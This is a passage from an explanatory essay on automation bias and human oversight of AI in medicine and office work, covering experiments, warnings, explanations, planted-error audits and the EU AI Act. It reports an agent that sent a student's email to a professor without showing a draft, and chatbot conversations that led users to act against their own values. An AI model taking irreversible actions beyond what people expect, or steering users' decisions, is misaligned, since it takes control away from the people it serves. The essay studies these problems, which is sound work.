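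To test the argument, suppose the system is never wrong about whether a lump is cancer, and the radiologist knows this. Deferring to the system would no longer mean acting against their own belief, because a reasonable person would believe the system despite the lump's spiky edges. There would be no repeated errors to learn from. The radiologist also could not trust the system too much, because its abilities would justify that trust. Jovchevski and colleagues themselves accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks that people cannot verify.

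Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue with an AI's help. The experts gave up their own estimate for the AI's conflicting one 67 times, which improved the result in 29 cases and worsened it in 38. Jovchevski and colleagues count only the 38 as automation bias, which also suggests that they object to deference because of the errors it causes. If they thought deference was wrong regardless of errors, they would count the other 29 too.

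Part of the argument from duty holds even if a system is always right about the facts. Whether a frail patient with cancer should have surgery also depends on what the patient wants from the time they have left. Someone has to set that aim, and it is unclear what it would mean for a system to be always right about it. The possibility of error is therefore the main reason not to defer on questions of fact, but the case against handing over the aim does not depend on it. Real systems make errors, and a person who defers without knowing how often is careless even if the system happens to be right.

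### What people notice when they hand over control

People can feel more or less in control than they are. In the notebook study, novices rated their own involvement about one level higher than the researchers did. Students in another experiment felt they had lost control even though the agent had largely done what they asked.

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students five everyday tasks to do with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, send email and run commands. The students rated the agent after each task on scales from 1 to 5. Their trust was lowest (3.10), and their wish for the agent to ask before acting was highest (4.65), when it wrote to a professor and sent the email without showing a draft. The student could not take the email back. The researchers considered another task higher in stakes, but there the agent only identified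 which file to submit for a grade, and the student could still check the file before submitting it. For that task, trust was 3.80 and the wish for the agent to ask first was 2.40.

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, though most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret" and describe the agent as going beyond what the students had authorised, yet the task was to have it draft and send the email. One student acknowledged having told it to send the message but still wanted a chance to review it first. The students seem to have wanted to keep the final decision even after delegating it.

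The researchers inferred regret from written comments, so the evidence for it is indirect. The students also rated the email task as the least successful of the five (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the others), so some of their discomfort may have come from doubts about quality. Because the tasks differed in several ways, the study cannot separate the effect of an action being irreversible from the effect of another person seeing it.

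People can regret what they have given up only if they notice it, and many may not. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom (Sharma and McCain) work at Anthropic, looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, make moral judgments that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. In some, users asked what to say to a romantic partner, appeared to send Claude's wording unchanged, and came back for the next message. In others, users asked whether they or their partner was in the wrong and accepted Claude's verdict.

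Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development. These figures measure the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user valued or did next. About 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018 percent) contained signs that the user had actually done something that did not fit their values. Some of these users had sent messages that the chatbot wrote and regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

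Sharma and colleagues think the true rate is probably higher, since people who regret an action may never tell the chatbot. However, the rate is so low that classification errors could noticeably inflate it. If the model wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, those errors would account for more than half of the 0.018 percent.

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of positive ratings than average. Conversations in which users showed signs of having acted against their values received a smaller share than average, but those in which users had adopted false beliefs still received a larger one. Satisfaction therefore seems to fall when people recognise a loss of control, not necessarily when it happens. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect a robust desire to defer.

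### The case for delegating

That desire can be reasonable, and acting on it can be an exercise of agency. A physician who confirms that a system reads certain images well, and uses the time saved to talk with patients, has set an aim and chosen a way to reach it. Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as a loss in itself, and they argue that losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, is disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately or act on their values.

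People have long relied on specialists. Patients cannot check most diagnoses, and a physician usually accepts a pathologist's report without examining the tissue. A pathologist can explain the report and answer for it, while an AI system cannot answer for anything. That difference is a reason to hold someone responsible for the system, perhaps the hospital or the manufacturer, but it does not mean that every physician should repeat the system's work.

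Insisting on human decisions can also harm patients by reducing accuracy. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians who could consult it. Sánchez describes a trial in which a system screened 900 people for diabetic eye disease with no specialist reviewing the images. It detected 87.2 percent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of people without the disease. Someone with no eye specialist nearby may reasonably prefer such screening to waiting for a human judgment.

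In arguing from duty, Jovchevski and colleagues draw on the debate about autonomous weapons, where the people at risk have no say in who or what decides. The argument is weaker in medicine, because a patient can have a say. If physicians owe their judgment to the patient, an informed patient should usually be able to release them from that duty and choose the more accurate system.

The defence hardly applies to the physician who signed the pneumonia diagnosis. That physician had not decided that the system was good enough for such cases, and the patient would have assumed that a physician had made the diagnosis.

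### When a person can take the work back

Delegation is informed when a person knows which decisions they are handing over and how often the system gets such decisions wrong. This is difficult with agents because some decisions come up only during the work. The analyst who delegated the notebook knew that the agent would write code, but not that it would decide what counted as leaving the company, so consenting to the task was not informed consent to that choice.

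Whether delegation is reversible depends partly on the action. A physician can stop an antibiotic but cannot undo a six-week delay in cancer care. Reversing delegation also requires someone who still has the skill and information to make the decision differently. If a hospital no longer has anyone who can read a scan without AI, it cannot take that work back by switching the system off.

Disagreeing with the system must also be a realistic option. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted software that predicts reoffending but preferred to use it because it lowered their professional risk. They had a reason to follow the software even though they did not trust it too much. A physician is in a similar position if they must justify every departure from the AI's advice and expect jurors to punish a wrong one.

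Experts and novices differ most in whether they can take the work back themselves. An expert who dislikes an agent's result can redo the part that seems wrong. A novice needs an expert's help to do that, and without it can do little more than accept the result, ask the agent to try again, or throw it away.

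## Measures meant to keep people engaged

People can take work back from an AI system only if they notice that something is wrong, and they notice less once they stop examining the work. Designers, employers and lawmakers have tried several ways to keep them examining it. Most of these measures take extra time. Some also make people reject more advice, whether right or wrong, so a fair test has to include both how often they reject right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

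### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing arranges a task so that people have to think when they might otherwise just accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 online participants, all novices, who chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to answer first, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. These groups followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice at once with an explanation or the AI's confidence. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The reduction in over-reliance was also larger for people who enjoy demanding thought.

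Ren's experiment with undergraduates suggests that answering before seeing a machine's advice is not enough alone to keep people from accepting bad advice. All of the students answered first, but those who then consulted ChatGPT accepted most of its wrong recommendations unless they also had to reflect before giving a final answer.

Experts who answer before seeing the AI's advice can still be misled. The dermatologists often replaced a correct answer with the AI's wrong one. The radiologists reading knee scans often kept a wrong answer even when the AI's advice was correct. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so it is unclear whether answering first protected these experts or made them stubborn.

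Answering before seeing the AI's advice probably suits tasks where the person is about as accurate as the AI. If the AI is much better, a firm first opinion mostly leads people to reject more correct advice. Answering first also uses up much of the time the aid was meant to save, and with an AI agent it would mean doing the whole task twice. An analyst could instead commit to a few choices before the agent starts, for example by writing down which column records who left. The analyst would then discover that no such column exists, and would do so before seeing a model with 90 percent accuracy. The notebook study did not test this suggestion.

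### Training

There is little evidence that courses on the weaknesses of AI help. The 44 physicians in Pakistan had taken one, and errors in ChatGPT's advice still lowered their scores, though the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

People may learn more from seeing an AI fail than from being told that it can. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, cite studies in which people who saw an AI make mistakes from the start followed its advice less. They add that a bad first impression can also make people too reluctant to use a good system. To keep participants from losing confidence in the AI, Chen and colleagues made its first five labels correct in every condition of the tutoring experiment. An employer could do the opposite and start training with realistic errors, including hard-to-spot ones such as an invented label.

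Years of work with a reliable aid do not replace such training and may even do harm. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss a problem the automation had not flagged.

### A second opinion on ChatGPT's advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent result for experts, from another trial in Pakistan. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI diagnosis diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a red, orange or green rating for each recommendation.

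The physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, averaged over all six cases (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the cues made no difference in the three cases with sound advice, they added about 15 points in the three with errors. In the trial with 44 physicians, inserted errors had lowered the average score by 14 points, so the cues may recover about half of such a loss. This comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT, and the confidence interval allows for a much smaller gain.

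Three language models produced the ratings. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, these were to be Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one model would be rating its own advice. Each model would give a confidence rating for the recommendation. The light would be red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher, and green only if all three ratings were 100 percent. Physicians in the trial always saw the two cues together, so the result does not show which one helped.

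The physicians probably moved some of their reliance from ChatGPT to the lights, since a physician who looks harder at a recommendation because it is marked red has let other machines direct their attention. But a red light does not supply a different diagnosis. The graders gave points for the evidence for and against each diagnosis and for the next steps, which a physician could not have gotten from the light alone.

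In terms of the checking inequality, the light changes *p*, the physician's estimate that this particular recommendation is wrong. It directs effort to the doubtful cases and away from the others, which helps only if the raters are good at spotting errors. Suppose that physicians catch 40 percent of wrong recommendations without lights. With lights, they catch 70 percent of those marked red but only 20 percent of the rest, because the absence of red reassures them. If the raters mark a share *s* of the wrong recommendations red, physicians catch

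0.7*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*) = 0.2 + 0.5*s*.

They then do better with the lights only if *s* is above 40 percent. These invented figures show how a poor second opinion can be worse than none.

The raters may do worse in a hospital than they did in the trial. Researchers had inserted the errors, and a model may spot planted errors more easily than the kind models tend to make themselves. Shi and colleagues also found that models are more likely than people to share one another's errors. In the notebook study, the reviewing agents missed the same label leakage as the agent that produced the work.

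### Warning people about errors

A warning is easier to provide than a rating because it does not depend on the case. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments with 616 people in total. Participants classified images of tissue from fictional patients by whether they showed more dark or light cells. Most had an AI's advice for the first 60 images, and everyone worked alone on the last 25. The AI made only one kind of error with each participant it advised, either reporting disease in healthy patients or missing disease. The images and the disease were invented so that prior knowledge could not influence the results, which makes every participant a novice.

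In the first experiment, some participants learned that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time and others that it was right 80 percent of the time. Although the two figures are equivalent, participants who learned the error rate followed wrong advice less often and were less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes when they later worked alone. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also made people less likely to repeat its mistakes on their own.

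The third experiment added a group that had no AI at any point. People who received the AI's advice still made more errors than this group, although the warning helped somewhat. In an earlier study with a similar task, people classified the images well without help, so the AI could add little. The third experiment therefore does not show that people would do better without AI in harder work, where they need more help.

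Stressing an AI's errors also has a less certain benefit than giving people some information about its accuracy. In earlier experiments by Kim and Song, which Vicente and Matute cite, people accepted less advice when they knew how accurate the AI was, and it made no difference whether they heard about its successes or its failures.

In many experiments, people received warnings but were still misled. Skitka's students knew that their monitoring aid was imperfect, and Lyell's medical students had instructions to check every alert. A general warning raises people's estimate of *p* equally for all advice, so it doesn't help them find the one recommendation in five that is wrong.

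### Explanations that persuade

An explanation concerns the particular case, so ideally a person would read the AI's reasons and find the bad one. This is not what happened in the tutoring experiment, where people saw GPT-4's written reasons beside its label. The rates for correct labels are calculated from the accuracy figures that Chen and colleagues published.

| | Tutors: label only / with reasons | Lay people: label only / with reasons |
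|---|---|---|
| Followed right labels | 79.4% / 84.5% | 86.6% / 88.4% |
| Rejected wrong labels | 34.0% / 25.0% | 24.5% / 20.3% |
| All judgments correct | 70.3% / 72.6% | 74.2% / 74.8% |
| Time per judgment | 5.9 s / 10.3 s | 6.9 s / 11.9 s |

The written reasons made both groups agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Judgments took much longer, but overall accuracy barely changed, and the small increases could be due to chance. Highlighting the relevant words in the tutor's response took about as long as the written reasons and had no clear effect on over-reliance.

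With changes of this size, explanations would improve the tutors' average accuracy if the AI were right in more than about 64 percent of cases, and the lay people's if it were right in more than about 70 percent. A company that measured only average accuracy could therefore adopt explanations without noticing that they made its staff worse at catching errors.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues suggest why the same explanation can both help and harm. They asked 200 online participants to classify prices with an AI's advice, and showed some of them which features had influenced each recommendation. The explanations made the system seem more transparent, which was directly linked to fewer cases in which people gave up a right answer for wrong advice. But transparency was also linked to more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger feeling that the AI was responsible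 for the outcome, and both were linked to more such cases. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not the trust or the sense of responsibility, so the evidence for these two routes is correlational. The participants were not recruited as experts in pricing.

Other displays have similar problems. Showing people an AI's intermediate steps made them worse at rejecting wrong answers in the fact-checking experiment. Showing the AI's stated confidence is useful only if that confidence is lower when the AI is wrong, but Xu and colleagues found that one model often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

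Designers can also make the aid less directive. Jovchevski and colleagues report Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that automation bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it supports a person's analysis. They also describe an experiment in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire. When an automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire, 75 percent of the pilots did so, compared with 25 percent with a traditional checklist.

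Sivaraman and colleagues built several displays for treating sepsis that leave more of the analysis to the physician. In one, the physician selects a treatment plan, and the system then predicts the risk that the patient will need a further drug and shows how often similar patients received that plan. The physician therefore starts with their own plan, much as in cognitive forcing, though a novice may not have a sensible one. Twenty-five physicians thought aloud while using the displays. Information like this led them to consider alternatives or resolve contradictions, but the researchers did not measure whether physicians caught more of the AI's errors.

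### An AI that withholds advice

An AI can also advise on some cases and leave the rest to the person, which researchers call abstention. Usually, the system withholds advice that is likely to be wrong. In the personal finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, the AI abstained at random, which showed how people respond to a selective adviser whose advice is no better than if it advised on every case.

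The AI's abstention made people who were confident in their own knowledge more receptive to its advice, and tended to make others less receptive. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that abstention spares confident people some of the effort of weighing advice, while the others have to decide alone and may also wonder why the AI said nothing. The participants rated their own expertise, so the study does not compare tested experts with novices.

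All the advice in this experiment was sound, so greater acceptance was an improvement, and an exploratory analysis suggested that the confident participants also became more accurate. With an AI that makes mistakes, the same change could mean more over-reliance. If an AI gives advice only when it is likely to be useful, people may assume that the advice must be right. Abstention would then be dangerous with a model that is confidently wrong, because the model would withhold advice in the wrong cases.

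Abstention might also benefit people by giving them some practice, since they have to do the work themselves whenever the AI gives no advice. The experiment did not test this.

### Questions and written reasons

Some measures take effect after a person has seen the advice. Jovchevski and colleagues, who object to deference on moral grounds, propose two. A reflection machine questions people about the reasons for their decision. A defeater is information that counts against the recommendation. In their example of the radiologist and the lung lump, a reflection machine could ask how a benign diagnosis accounts for the spiky edges, and the patient's smoking could serve as a defeater.

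These philosophical proposals have not been tested directly. The closest test is Ren's, in which a short reflection reduced students' acceptance of wrong advice by more than a third. Those students were novices, and their reflection did not include system-generated questions about the particular case. To generate such questions, a system would have to identify the evidence that conflicts with the recommendation. If it used the same model that gave the recommendation, it might overlook the same evidence.

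Employers can require people to write down why they accepted the advice. The case for this comes from research on accountability. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in 1998 that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no difference, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Requiring written reasons may therefore help novices more than professionals, who often already have a firm sense of how responsible they feel.

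If people must justify only departures from the AI's advice, agreeing becomes the easier choice. Requiring them to justify accepting it as well removes that advantage but adds paperwork. Bainbridge warned that people can fill in a log without taking in what they write, and they can also have an AI write the justification. A general request for reasons is easier to answer without looking at the work than a narrow question such as "Which column records who left, and where did it come from?"

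### Audits and practice without AI

An employer who wants to know whether people can still work without an aid has to test them without it. Audits of real work need many cases. Suppose a hospital wants to detect a fall in one endoscopist's adenoma detection rate from 28 to 22 percent, about the size of the fall in the Polish study. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, the hospital would need about 810 unaided colonoscopies before and another 810 after. Even the four Polish centres together had fewer than that. Such an audit can monitor a department, but it would take years to detect one person's decline.

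Planted errors give an answer sooner because every case is informative. About 36 planted errors at each time would usually be enough to detect a drop from 80 to 50 percent in the share of errors a reviewer catches in an agent's notebooks. They would also measure the skill that matters most for oversight, noticing mistakes while the aid is on, and a novice's first results would provide the baseline that novices otherwise lack. But someone has to design realistic errors and remove them before they do harm, and reviewers may try harder if they know they are being tested.

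Scheduled work without AI is meant to keep people's skills from declining. Bainbridge suggested in 1983 that operators could control a plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or else practise on a simulator. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that hospitals are now introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment. Tanner reports that Eric Poon, who heads health information at Duke Health, told a conference that "everybody is uncomfortable" when the AI is not there. Poon wants the profession to decide which skills clinicians must retain.

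It is unclear how much unaided practice is enough. The endoscopists in Poland still did 47 percent of their colonoscopies without AI during the months when their unaided detection rate was lower. If AI caused that drop, regular unaided work did not prevent it. At the Japanese hospital, where about half of the colonoscopies took place without AI, detection did not decline. Neither study compared different amounts of unaided practice, and both involved experts. For novices, the closest evidence comes from learning experiments, in which people who did the exercises themselves usually performed better afterwards.

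Practising without the software on real patients also puts them at risk. Going by the pooled colonoscopy trials, a hospital that turned the software off for one colonoscopy in ten would fail to find an adenoma in about 8 more patients per 1,000. Practising on recorded cases with known outcomes avoids this risk, but clinicians cannot learn to steer the instrument from a recording. In an office, the drawback is mainly the time practice takes, and an analyst could write one important part of each project by hand.

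### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices, covered by Annex I. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

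- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the law calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

None of these requirements applies yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened a separate duty on training. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

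A duty to keep people aware of automation bias is weak if aware people make the same errors. The 44 physicians had studied how to evaluate a language model's output critically, and Vicente and Matute's warnings reduced harm but did not eliminate it. Awareness is also hard to verify, because a provider can show that a warning appeared on the screen but not that it changed what anyone checked. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the law for concentrating on providers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a software manufacturer's warning cannot solve the problem a hospital creates by giving a physician two minutes per patient.

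The other parts of Article 14 could do more. Regulators could read "effectively" in the design requirement as requiring evidence that oversight works, such as the share of planted errors that overseers catch. The technical standards that might settle such questions are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, and it covers quality management.

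Article 14 is most specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person catches half of the false matches and they err independently, together they catch three-quarters, but the second person adds nothing when the same resemblance misleads both.
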